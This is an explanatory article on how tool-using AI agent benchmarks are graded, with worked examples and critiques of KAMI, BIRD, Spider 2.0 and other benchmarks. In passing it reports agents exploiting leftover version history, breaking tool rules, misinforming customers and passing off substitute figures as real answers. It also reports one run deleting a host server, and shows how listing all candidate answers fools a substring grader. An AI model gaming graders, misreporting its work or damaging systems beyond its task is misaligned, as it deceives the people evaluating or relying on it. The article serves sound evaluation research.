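# Automatically graded benchmarks for tool-using language model agents

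## What an automatically graded agent benchmark consists of

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking a model's answers. Older benchmarks mostly compared the model's answer to a question with a stored answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In an agent benchmark, the model instead receives a job and tools, such as a command line or access to a database. It works on the job over many steps, and then a program checks whether it succeeded. Researchers use the scores to track progress, and companies use them to choose between models. Both tend to read a score of 60% as meaning that the agent can do 60% of such jobs, which is true only if the program grades correctly and the jobs test what they appear to test.

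In a small invented example, a folder named `invoices` holds twelve text files, one per invoice. The agent is instructed to move every invoice above €1,000 into a folder named `large` and report their total. Four invoices qualify, for €1,240.00, €1,480.50, €2,310.00 and €3,119.75, so the correct total is €8,150.25. A fifth invoice is for exactly €1,000 and should stay where it is.

### The agent loop

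An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then produces either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as `shell`, with given arguments, such as the command `ls invoices`. The software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

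On the invoice task, an agent might list the folder, print the twelve files, issue four move commands and end with a sentence giving the total. The model only generates text, and the harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. The harness also supplies the tools, passes messages and sets limits on time and turns. In a long run, the prompt can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call. The Codex harness then replaces the history with a shorter version.

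The harness affects the score, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together. A harness can also fail on its own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had halted the coordinating agent, and the harness had then returned a final answer that no agent produced. Anyone who graded only the answers would have attributed those failures to the model.

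### The parts of a task

A typical task has an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers (isolated systems with their own files and programs), gives each part its own file or folder, according to the *Overview* in its documentation.

The instruction is the text the agent receives. The environment consists of the files, databases, programs and, in some benchmarks, simulated people that the agent can act on. For the invoice task, it is a container with the twelve files and an empty folder named `large`. Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment, because anything left from one attempt can help or hinder the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier attempts.

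The reference solution is a known correct answer, query, patch or action sequence that the task author uses to build the verifier. Here it could be a short script that makes the four moves and prints 8,150.25. In Harbor, a stand-in agent named Oracle copies the solution into the environment and runs it. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a guide to the same file layout, describes this as a sanity check. If the verifier rejects the reference solution, something is wrong with the task. Even if the solution passes, the verifier might still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

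The verifier is the code that determines whether a run passed. Harbor requires a script, `test.sh`, that writes the reward to a file as a number. The reward can reflect partial credit, such as 0.75 for an agent that moved three of the four invoices, though many benchmarks allow only 0 or 1.

### What a grader can inspect

When the agent stops, it leaves a closing message, an end state (the contents of the environment at that moment) and a trajectory (a record of every message, tool call and result in the run). A grader can read the message, inspect the environment, run programs in it or check the trajectory, and each of these methods misses different mistakes.

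One line of code can check the final answer by searching the closing message for "8,150.25". An agent that adds up the right amounts but moves no files passes this check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that a substring search also accepts a message that lists every possible answer. On the invoice task, an agent could pass by listing twelve totals: the largest invoice, the sum of the two largest, and so on up to the sum of all twelve. A correct answer in another format, such as "8150.25", fails. Anthropic met this problem on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other faults, the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so the rigid matching accounts for only part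 of the increase.

To check the end state, the verifier lists the files in both folders and compares the lists with the expected ones. This detects an agent that moved nothing, but not a wrong total in the closing message or anything outside the comparison. If the code looks only at `large`, an agent that copies the four invoices instead of moving them passes, and so does one that deletes the other eight. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that the comparison also cover things the task should leave alone, and that it allow for every end state a successful agent could reach. These two requirements conflict, because a strict comparison of whole folders would reject an agent that did everything right and also saved a harmless note with the total. An agent that does nothing also passes when the right response is to change nothing, as it would be if no invoice exceeded €1,000.

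Tests are used when the agent has to produce a program. Suppose the instruction also asked for a script that will sort next month's invoices in the same way. The verifier can run that script on a new folder with known contents and check the result. This has the advantage of checking what the script does regardless of how the agent wrote it, but it covers only the inputs that the test's author thought of. If no test invoice is for exactly €1,000, a script that moves invoices of €1,000 or more, instead of only those over €1,000, passes. Tests can also include requirements that are missing from the instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one particular path.

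The trajectory holds the most information. An agent might delete the whole `invoices` folder by mistake, restore it from a backup and then finish the job. The end state would be correct, and only the trajectory would show the deletion. Wang and colleagues write a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and observations, x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, x_T. In their formulation, task completion depends only on the last state x_T. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action aₜ be authorised and that certain conditions, such as "no invoice is lost", hold throughout.

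Breaches of this kind are common in runs that pass. *Willful Disobedience (2026)* describes agents that did sums in their own text although their rules required a calculator tool. A grader that checks only outcomes gives full marks if the sums are correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined three models' successful runs on a customer-service benchmark and classed between 27% and 78% of them as "corrupt", meaning that the agent had broken a rule, misinformed the customer or committed a similar fault. GPT-5, one of the three models examined, also did the grading. The range depends on its accuracy as a grader and on how strictly one reads the rules, though the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand.

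Grading the trajectory can also produce errors. If a verifier requires the agent to read every invoice before moving any, it rejects an agent that moves each invoice right after reading it. Anthropic considers such checks too rigid and generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. A list of tool calls is also weak evidence of their effect, because a move command stays in the record even if a later command undid the move. As Cao and colleagues point out, a log of tools and parameters does not show whether the agent's statements to the user were true. A person or program has to compare those statements with the data.

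Many verifiers combine checks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use two in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One checks the final database, and the other checks whether the agent's messages include required pieces of information. Each check gives a score of 0 or 1, and the scores are multiplied, so a run must pass both. They note that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because the agent might have acted without the customer's confirmation.

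### Code, model judges and people

Code is the cheapest grader to run. It is also fast, gives the same result on the same evidence, and can be debugged. However, it requires more work beforehand to write tasks that have only one right outcome. Yao and colleagues describe this as trading slow, careful annotation for fast evaluation. To find ambiguous instructions in their retail tasks, they ran each task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with zero or low success rates.

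A model judge, a language model used as a grader, can handle varied answers. It can recognise "€8.150,25" as the right total in continental notation, and it can assess whether an explanation to a customer was clear. It costs more per run than code and may return different verdicts on the same run. It also needs calibration, in which people grade a sample of the same runs so that the developers know how often the judge is wrong. Human graders cost the most and take the longest. Researchers usually treat their verdicts as the standard for the other graders, although experts disagree too. Anthropic counts a task as good only if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. It advises using code where possible, model judges where necessary and people sparingly, as a check on both.

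### Wrong verdicts and what they do to a score

A false pass is a run that the verifier accepts although the agent did not do the task properly, as with the copied invoices above. A false fail is a run that the verifier rejects although the agent did the task properly, as with the total without its comma. The boundary case of €1,000 could produce either error, depending on whether the verifier checks for "greater than" or "at least". According to Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instructed agents in some of its own tasks to reach a given threshold, but its grading code required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost marks.

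Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means the verifier returns "pass" if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A benchmark can satisfy either condition without the other. If an earlier run left a file with the four names and the total in the container, an agent could copy from it, move the right invoices and give the right figure. The verifier would be correct to pass it, but the run would not be evidence that the agent can read invoices. Task validity would also fail if one invoice were a scanned image and the agent had no tool for opening images, because even a capable agent would fail the task. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, undermines task validity in the same way as the leftover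 file. Zhu and colleagues found violations of each condition in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

The effect of wrong verdicts on a score follows from simple bookkeeping. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of failed runs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and b the share of successful runs that it wrongly rejects. Then

reported score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If s = 0.40, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, then out of 100 runs, 40 succeed and the verifier accepts 38 of them. It also accepts 6 of the 60 failures, so the reported score is 0.44. This is only 0.04 above the true success rate, but 6 of the 44 passes, about one in seven, are false.

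Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the same relation for model judges, and the algebra applies to any grader that returns one of two verdicts. They show that grading errors raise the measured score when the true success rate s is below a/(a + b) and lower it when s is higher. With the error rates above, that threshold is two thirds. An agent with a true success rate of 0.90 would score 0.865, and an agent that never succeeds would score 0.10.

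If a and b are known, the true rate is s = (reported score − a)/(1 − a − b), which here gives 0.34/0.85 = 0.40 again. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It is a standard way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Finding a and b is the difficult part, because it requires trusted verdicts on a sample of runs. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 and a reported score of 0.3, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-graded examples, even with unlimited test runs.

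A comparison between two agents is reliable despite these errors only if a and b are the same for both. Suppose a second agent succeeds less often, with s = 0.35, but its failures often look finished, so the verifier accepts 20% of them. With b unchanged at 0.05, it scores 0.46, which is higher than the better agent's 0.44.

Researchers often measure how well two graders agree with Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of runs on which they agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grades a run as a pass. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the worked example, a verifier and an infallible human grader agree on 92 runs out of 100 and would agree on about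 51 by chance, so κ is about 0.84.

### Repeated attempts

The same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because a model's output varies from run to run. Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds on a task with probability 0.8, and k = 4:

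pass@4 = 1 − (1 − 0.8)⁴ = 0.998

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 0.41

Pass@k suits work where one good result is enough and someone can identify it, such as searching for a program that passes its tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer expects a correct result. An accounts department that runs the invoice agent each week would care about pass^k.

The true probability is unknown in practice, and substituting an observed success rate into these formulas gives biased results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code (2021)* shows that this substitution consistently underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k. To avoid the bias, evaluators can make n attempts, where n is greater than k, and count the c successes. The share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is an unbiased estimate of pass^k.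 One minus the share that contain only failures, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 0.33, whereas substituting the observed rate gives 0.41.

Benchmarks average these figures over tasks, and the average depends on how an agent's failures are spread across them. An agent with a success rate of 0.8 on every task has a pass^4 of 0.41. An agent that always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 0.8. Real agents fall in between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have almost always succeeded on many tasks and usually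 failed on others.

When a strong model attempts a task 100 times and fails every time, Anthropic advises checking the instruction and the grader first, because the task is usually broken.

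## File, spreadsheet and database tasks built from random templates: the KAMI benchmark

Benchmarks with fixed tasks are especially open to contamination, because their answers stay the same after publication. One way to avoid this is to publish only a template for each task and have a program fill in the details before each attempt. Roig (2025) takes this approach in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, which presents the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI). KAMI tests agents on routine office work, such as creating folders, extracting text from files, summarising spreadsheets and querying databases. It is named after Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, which sells agent software to businesses.

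### From template to verdict

KAMI uses PICARD, a method Roig published earlier in 2025. Each PICARD task has a question template with named variables, a description of the files or tables the agent will need, and a formula for the correct answer. Before each attempt, the software draws a value for every variable from a range of numbers or a pool of words. It then builds a sandbox, a working area with newly generated files, and applies the formula to those files to get the answer key. When the agent stops, the verifier compares its output with the key.

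In the template numbered Q501, the agent has to count the orders above a certain amount from customers in a certain region. It must save the count in a JSON file (a text file of named values) under the name `num_big_orders`. The variables are the name of the database file, the region and the amount, which lies between 10,000 and 20,000. Suppose the software draws `harbor.db`, "west" and 14,000. It creates an SQLite database, which is a database stored in a single file, with four tables. The agent needs two of them: a table of customers, with the region in a column named `LOC_CD`, and a table of orders, with the amount in `ORD_AMT`. A real instance has at least 200 customers and 750 orders, but five invented orders are enough to follow the grading:

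| Order | Customer's region (`LOC_CD`) | Amount (`ORD_AMT`) |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | west | 15,200 |
| 102 | east | 18,900 |
| 103 | west | 14,000 |
| 104 | west | 21,750 |
| 105 | west | 9,400 |

The formula is a database query that contains the same variables as the instruction, so the software puts the same region and amount into both. In a slightly shortened form, the query for this instance is:

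```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM enterprise_orders
JOIN enterprise_customers ON CUST_REF = CUST_ID
WHERE LOC_CD = 'west' AND ORD_AMT > 14000
```

Orders 101 and 104 meet both conditions, so the correct answer is 2. An agent passes if its JSON file holds that number under the right name. An agent that ignores the region counts 3 and fails. An agent that searches for "West" with a capital letter also fails, because SQLite treats it as a different value and finds no matches. An agent that gives the right number in its closing message but never creates the file fails too.

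False passes are possible for the same reasons as in the invoice example. If no order is for exactly the threshold amount, the verifier does not detect when an agent confuses "above" with "at least". It also does not detect any damage outside the JSON file.

The formula can also cause false fails. Q502 has six questions about a similar database, two of which concern a randomly chosen company. The generator creates only 8 to 15 companies, and the chosen one may not be among them. The answer key then contains a zero, and an agent that enters "not found" fails, although a manager might prefer that answer. In Q602, an easier version of the task, Roig added a sentence telling agents to answer 0 in this case. A fault like this would affect one task in a fixed benchmark, but here it can recur in any of the 240 instances that each model receives.

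### Nineteen templates and 4,560 items

Version 0.1 of KAMI has nineteen templates in seven categories:

| Category | Templates | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | 2 | Reply with one given word and nothing else |
| Filesystem operations | 2 | Create named files in a named folder |
| Text search and extraction | 4 | Copy certain lines or words from a long text |
| CSV processing | 3 | Calculate the average age of the customers in a spreadsheet file |
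| Database processing (standard) | 3 | Count large orders from one region |
| Database processing (guided) | 2 | The same, with a hint and clearer column names |
| Response format | 3 | The same count, delivered in a prescribed format |

The software creates 30 instances of each template, or 570 items in all, and runs the whole suite eight times, for a total of 4,560 items per model. Roig tested 35 configurations, each a model with particular settings on particular hardware, so some models appear more than once. Six of the configurations had fewer runs because of technical problems.

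*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes the harness, which gave every agent 29 tools, including ones that read files, write files and run Python code. Each agent could make one tool call per round, for at most 20 rounds. The sandboxes were not sealed off from the host computer, so some agents left stray files and folders on it, and in one case the server that ran the agents was deleted. Roig repeated the runs that such accidents had stopped and plans to use separate containers in later versions.

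Each run produces one score, the percentage of its 570 items that the agent passed. If ā is the mean of R run scores and s is their standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval is

ā ± t · s/√R

where t is a constant from Student's t-distribution that allows for the small number of runs. For eight runs, it is 2.36. The best configuration had a mean of 88.75% and a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so the margin is 2.36 × 1.19/√8, or about 1.0 point, and the interval runs from 87.8% to 89.7%.

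The standard deviation is itself an estimate from only eight runs. With R runs, its relative standard error is approximately 1/√(2(R − 1)), which for R = 8 is 1/√14, or 26.7%. The true value could easily be 0.9 or 1.5 points instead of 1.19, so a model that looks steadier than another may not be. Reducing this uncertainty to 10% would take 51 runs.

The standard deviation, which Roig presents as a measure of reliability, mostly reflects the number of items in a run. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, had a standard deviation of 0.93 points. If it had passed items from each template at its average rate for that template, with every item independent of the others, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with a certain job would learn more from the agent's success rate on the matching template.

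The interval also doesn't account for the choice of templates. Q501, its guided version Q601 and the three format templates all require the same count of large orders from one region. These are 5 of the 19 templates, or 26% of the overall score. A different selection of office tasks could shift a model's score by much more than one point.

### The scores

The results date from October 2025, when many of the models were already old, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. A compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 scored highest, at 88.8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 75.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 74.6% and Llama 3.1 70B 73.4%. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 10.5%.

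An overall score can hide very different profiles. Roig lists the number of passes per template for Llama 4 Maverick and for Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model, which ran both with and without a "thinking" mode that makes it write out its reasoning first. The percentages below are based on 240 attempts each:

| Template | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 14B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q202: create a tree of folders and files | 98% | 96% | 60% |
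| Q302: copy seven lines from a text | 69% | 94% | 66% |
| Q303: copy two words, given their positions | 39% | 0% | 43% |
| Q401: count and average from one CSV file | 84% | 0.4% | 64% |
| Q403: one sum, with three irrelevant CSV files | 67% | 0% | 47% |
| Q501: count large orders in a database | 97% | 20% | 85% |
| Q503: revenue from three linked tables | 55% | 100% | 92% |
| Q601: Q501 with a hint and a clearer column name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
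| All nineteen templates | 74.6% | 58.7% | 69.1% |

With thinking turned off, Qwen3 14B calculated revenue from three tables correctly every time but did very poorly on tasks with CSV files. Turning thinking on fixed most of the CSV failures, but the model produced eleven times as much output and got worse at creating folders.

Qwen3 14B passed Q503 every time but Q501 only one time in five, even though Q503 requires the more complicated query. The column names probably explain the difference. The region is in a column named `REGION` in Q503 but in `LOC_CD` in Q501. Roig found that models often guessed the database's structure without looking, or made wrong assumptions about what `LOC_CD` contained. Q601 renames the column to `REGION` and advises the agent to inspect the structure first. Models averaged 19.6 passes out of 30 on Q501 and 29.3 on Q601. Q601 also has a fixed threshold of 20,000,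 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hint, but much of Q501's difficulty seems to come from the obscure abbreviation `LOC_CD`.

Similar help with the six-question task had mixed effects. The average rose only from 5.8 to 7.3 passes out of 30, and the leading model's success rate fell in two separate tests, from 72% to 56% and from 68% to 59%. Roig read the failed runs and found that, with the hint, the model more often changed a value such as "active" to "Active", as if following a convention for databases. It also stopped checking the values in the tables, which it had occasionally done without the hint.

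The harness also affected scores. When a Python program ran correctly but printed nothing, the tool reported that the code had run successfully "with no output". Some models treated this as a failure. On Q303, the leading model sometimes stopped using Python, tried to count the words without code and got the count wrong. It passed 58% of these items, while Llama 4 Scout passed 80% despite scoring 24 points lower overall.

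*Benchmarking Leadership in Open and Proprietary Models* (Lewis, 2026) added 39 models in January 2026, including many available only through their developers' services. Lewis works for Signal65, a testing firm that developed KAMI with Kamiwaza. GPT-5 led with 95.7%, followed by the open model GLM-4.6 with 92.6%. But GPT-5 passed only 62% of the items in Q402, which requires six figures from four CSV files. One wrong figure fails the item, so an agent that gets each figure right 92% of the time would pass about that share of the items.

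Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 scored 89.1% and GPT-5.1 76.2%, both with the same reasoning setting as GPT-5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.4%, against 74.0% for Claude Haiku 3.5, although it passed every filesystem task. The scores alone don't show whether these models are weaker or were held back by the harness, whose limit of one tool call per round would disadvantage a model used to issuing several at once.

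The way a provider runs a model can also move its score outside the confidence interval. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.6% in October, with an interval from 70.4% to 72.9%, but Lewis lists it at 78.25%. Lewis tested some models on several platforms and kept the highest score for each, which favours them over models tested on only one.

### What went wrong in failed runs

To study failures, Roig read 900 trajectories by hand, covering 30 attempts by each of three models at each of ten of the templates. The models were Granite 4 Small, which scored 58.5% overall, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 92.2%. Roig noted patterns while reading instead of starting with a list of errors, then looked for them in the other models' runs, and found four recurring kinds of failure.

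Agents acted without first inspecting the data, for example by querying a column that did not exist. When something was missing, they also tried to help by substituting something else. If the company in the question was not in the database, an agent might report the figures of one with a similar name. This is a worse mistake than a crash, because the report looks complete. Irrelevant files and tables misled some agents. In Q503, for instance, the question concerns the customers' regions, but a table of suppliers also has a column named `REGION`. On longer tasks, agents made malformed tool calls, repeated themselves endlessly and recovered poorly from errors.

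Model size did not explain the differences well. Maverick has more than twelve times as many parameters as Granite but did only slightly better on some templates. DeepSeek V3.1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3 but scored 33 points higher than the 59.4% that V3 scored in Lewis's tests. Roig attributes this gap to additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, often ones that software can grade.

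The categories come from one researcher's reading, so another reader might have chosen different ones. Roig also explained the failures without checking the verifier. No one graded the runs independently, so there is no estimate of how many of KAMI's passes and fails were wrong.

### Does KAMI show that other benchmarks mislead?

Roig argues that popular benchmarks poorly predict how agents perform in ordinary business tasks, and calls this the "agentic disconnect". The main example is τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Qwen3 14B without thinking on KAMI (73.4% to 58.7%) but lower on τ²-bench Telecom (15% to 32%), so a company choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on which benchmark it relied on.

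Roig lists KAMI and τ²-bench scores for 18 configurations, and the two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Roig treats KAMI as the measure of practical performance and finds that other benchmarks deviate from it, but the same table could equally be used to show that KAMI fails to predict performance in customer service. Roig did not collect the outside evidence needed to decide between these readings, such as the same agents' success in real jobs or professionals' judgments of their work.

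A simpler explanation is that the two benchmarks test different work. A KAMI agent gets a complete instruction and works alone for at most 20 rounds. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of about 60 steps in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, though these steps may not correspond exactly to KAMI's rounds. A model could be good at short database queries but lose track of a long conversation. All 18 configurations also scored between 10% and 35% on τ²-bench Telecom, so differences of a few points there may be noise.

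The claim that KAMI resembles office work is fair for its database and CSV tasks. It is weaker for the text tasks, in which agents do things few employees ever have to do, such as retrieving the 47th and 169th words of a meaningless text.

The case against aggregate rankings is weaker than Roig suggests. Roig dismisses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, as an unreliable predictor of performance on such tasks, but its rank correlation with KAMI is about 0.56 across the 24 configurations with both scores. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, and without them the correlation would be about 0.86. Excluding the worst cases after the fact makes the index look more reliable, but Haiku's index score was only an estimate.

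Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Roig concludes that companies will need customised tools for their agents, which could benefit Roig's firm because it sells agent software. Signal65 supplied the computing power for the original tests, and its *Agentic AI Infographic* (2025) uses KAMI to promote Dell servers. However, Roig printed all nineteen templates with their answer formulas, so anyone can check the grading rules, which many benchmark makers do not allow.

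### Whether random generation defeats contamination

PICARD prevents an agent from relying on a memorised answer, such as 2 for `harbor.db`, because the next `harbor.db` will contain different orders. The agent's developers could still have trained it on the template. The published appendix shows that `LOC_CD` contains regions, that the values are in lower case and that zero can be a correct answer. Anyone could also write a similar generator to produce thousands of practice tasks. A model trained on them would do better on Q501 even if the training didn't help it with another company's database.

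Such training can teach a model a useful skill, such as inspecting an unfamiliar database before querying it, and the higher score then reflects that skill. But if the model learns only what `LOC_CD` means, the benchmark has lost its task validity. Generating more instances of the old templates would not distinguish these cases, but comparing scores on the published templates with scores on new, unpublished ones could.

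Theiner (2026), in *Is procedural generation really contamination-resistant?*, is testing whether models memorise published data from a randomly generated benchmark. The benchmark, PARAMETR-Bench, generates data-analysis tasks from physics, in which agents study simulated measurements such as the spectra of galaxies. Each task comes from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same data. Theiner published four seeds and their data so that they could easily enter training sets, and kept another set private. If future models do better on the public seeds than on the private ones, they have probably memorised some of the published data.

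The baseline results are from May 2026, and Theiner plans to repeat the test after about a year, once developers have trained new models. Until then, Theiner describes contamination resistance as "a design property rather than a demonstrated capability". Even after the repeat, a gap of zero would be ambiguous. It could mean that the published data never reached a training set, or that a model had learned the templates and improved equally on both sets of seeds, which go through the same generator. With four tasks and four seeds, each set has only 16 instances per model, so a small effect could also go unnoticed.

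PARAMETR-Bench also extends run-time answer keys to tasks with many steps. Theiner writes grading criteria with blanks, and the generator fills in the correct values. For example, one criterion is whether the agent found a certain galaxy's redshift to be between 0.02928 and 0.03028, where the correct value is 0.02978. A model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then decides whether the agent's answer meets each criterion. Generating the values keeps the criteria consistent with the data, but Theiner points out that a bug in the generator affects every set of criteria derived from it.

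Even with a correct answer key, a task may not test what it was designed to test. In one particle-physics task, the agent was supposed to read a detector's layout from an image, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image and worked out the layout from the measurements instead. Theiner, who designed the task, had not thought of this solution, which a simplification in the task made possible, but accepted it as legitimate.

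### Adjustable difficulty in ACE-Bench

Random values can also make one instance much harder than another, as with the missing company in Q502. Roig acknowledges this for PICARD templates in general. Theiner tried to control difficulty with three settings, but two models scored lower on "easy" than on "medium", perhaps by chance, because there were only two seeds.

Yang and colleagues built ACE-Bench to control difficulty more precisely. Each task is a grid of 35 cells, such as a course timetable of five days with seven periods each. Most cells already contain a course, and the agent has to fill the H hidden cells, choosing each course from a list of 25 candidates. Conditions apply to each cell, such as a maximum price, and to the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. Some wrong candidates break the conditions of their own cell, so the agent can rule them out quickly. Others,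 called decoys, fit their cell but make the whole timetable invalid. H determines how long the task takes, and the total number of decoys, B, determines how much the agent has to think ahead.

The generator first creates a solution by filling the whole grid at random, and derives conditions that this solution satisfies. Then it hides H cells and goes through them in order, adding decoys. It accepts a decoy only if choosing it would break a condition on the whole grid, whatever combination of correct candidates and decoys fills the earlier cells, assuming all later cells are filled correctly.

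This guarantees a single solution. If a completed grid satisfies the conditions of each cell but contains at least one decoy, every choice after the last decoy in the order is correct. The generator checked exactly this situation, so the grid must break a condition. The verifier can therefore compare an agent's grid with the original without rejecting a valid alternative. KAMI also ensures a single answer by using only questions with one numerical or textual answer.

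Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on 324 instances across six subjects, including timetables, shopping and travel plans. Scores ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. They examined the effects of H and B in three models, which needed more steps as H grew (with no decoys) and scored lower as B grew (with H fixed at 15). On average, then, both settings work as intended. But each combination of H and B has only six instances, one per subject, so a difference between two neighbouring combinations means little.

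This control makes ACE-Bench less realistic. The agent gets its information from prepared files through a few fixed tools, and every task has the same logical form, whether it concerns courses or computer parts. Someone who knows that form could write a short program to solve the grids, so a model trained on many of them might learn the method and score well at any difficulty level.

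## Database questions scored by running the query: BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD and Spider 2.0 use existing databases on subjects such as schools, patents and Formula 1 races. People wrote the questions and the reference answers, whereas KAMI generates its own databases, so its software can also compute the right answers. Each reference answer is a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving and changing data in a database. The agent gets a question in English and must write a query that answers it, a task researchers call text-to-SQL.

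### Execution accuracy

BIRD and Spider 2.0 run the agent's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the tables they return. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the two tables match. Comparing the text of the queries doesn't work well, because there are many ways to write the same query.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Most questions come with a hint that explains a term or gives a formula. To pass, an agent's query must return the same set of rows as the reference query. The comparison ignores row order and repeated rows, so an agent asked to rank drivers from slowest to fastest can pass with an unsorted list. The columns must be the same and in the same order, so a query that returns an extra column fails. According to the project's website,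 *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the developers made an allowance for ties in July 2023. If several rows share the highest value, a query may return one of them or all of them.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser rule for its 632 tasks because many questions do not specify which columns to return. Annotators mark the columns that matter for each task, and each of these must appear somewhere in the agent's table. For one question, which asks for a report on the year-to-date performance of the "Magnificent 7" technology stocks, the script checks only the ticker symbols and the changes in price.

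| | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | Ignored | Ignored or required, depending on the task |
| Column order | Must match | Ignored |
| Extra columns | Cause a fail | Ignored |

Lei and colleagues report that their rule greatly reduces false fails without adding false passes. But the rule compares one column at a time, so when row order doesn't count, a table with the right seven tickers and the right seven changes could pass even if some changes are listed beside the wrong tickers.

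### Right results from wrong queries

A wrong query can return the right table by coincidence. Suppose the question is which driver had the slowest third lap, and the database stores the lap times as text:

| `driver_id` | `lap_time` |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1:24.310 |
| 2 | 1:31.875 |
| 3 | 2:04.118 |
| 4 | 1:29.002 |

A correct query converts the times to seconds and returns driver 3, who took 124.118 seconds. A careless agent might write this instead:

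```
SELECT driver_id FROM laps
ORDER BY lap_time DESC LIMIT 1
```

This query sorts the times as text, character by character. It also returns driver 3, because "2" comes after "1", so the agent passes. Now add a fifth row:

| `driver_id` | `lap_time` |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11:00.365 |

The right answer is now driver 5, who took eleven minutes. The careless query still returns driver 3 because "11:00.365" starts with a "1", so the verifier rejects it.

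The example is a simplified version of a real BIRD question about the French Grand Prix. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found that BIRD's reference query sorted the times as text. They corrected the query and added a row with the time "11:00.365" so that sorting as text would give a wrong answer.

Missing conditions can go unnoticed in the same way. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" but passes because every relevant employee in the database earns more than that. A wrong query is especially likely to pass when the correct result is an empty table, since many wrong queries also return nothing. Li and colleagues guarded against this by having experts adjust any question whose reference query returned no result.

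A more general remedy is to test on several databases. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) defines a query Q as equivalent to the reference Q\* if

Q(D) = Q\*(D) for every possible database D

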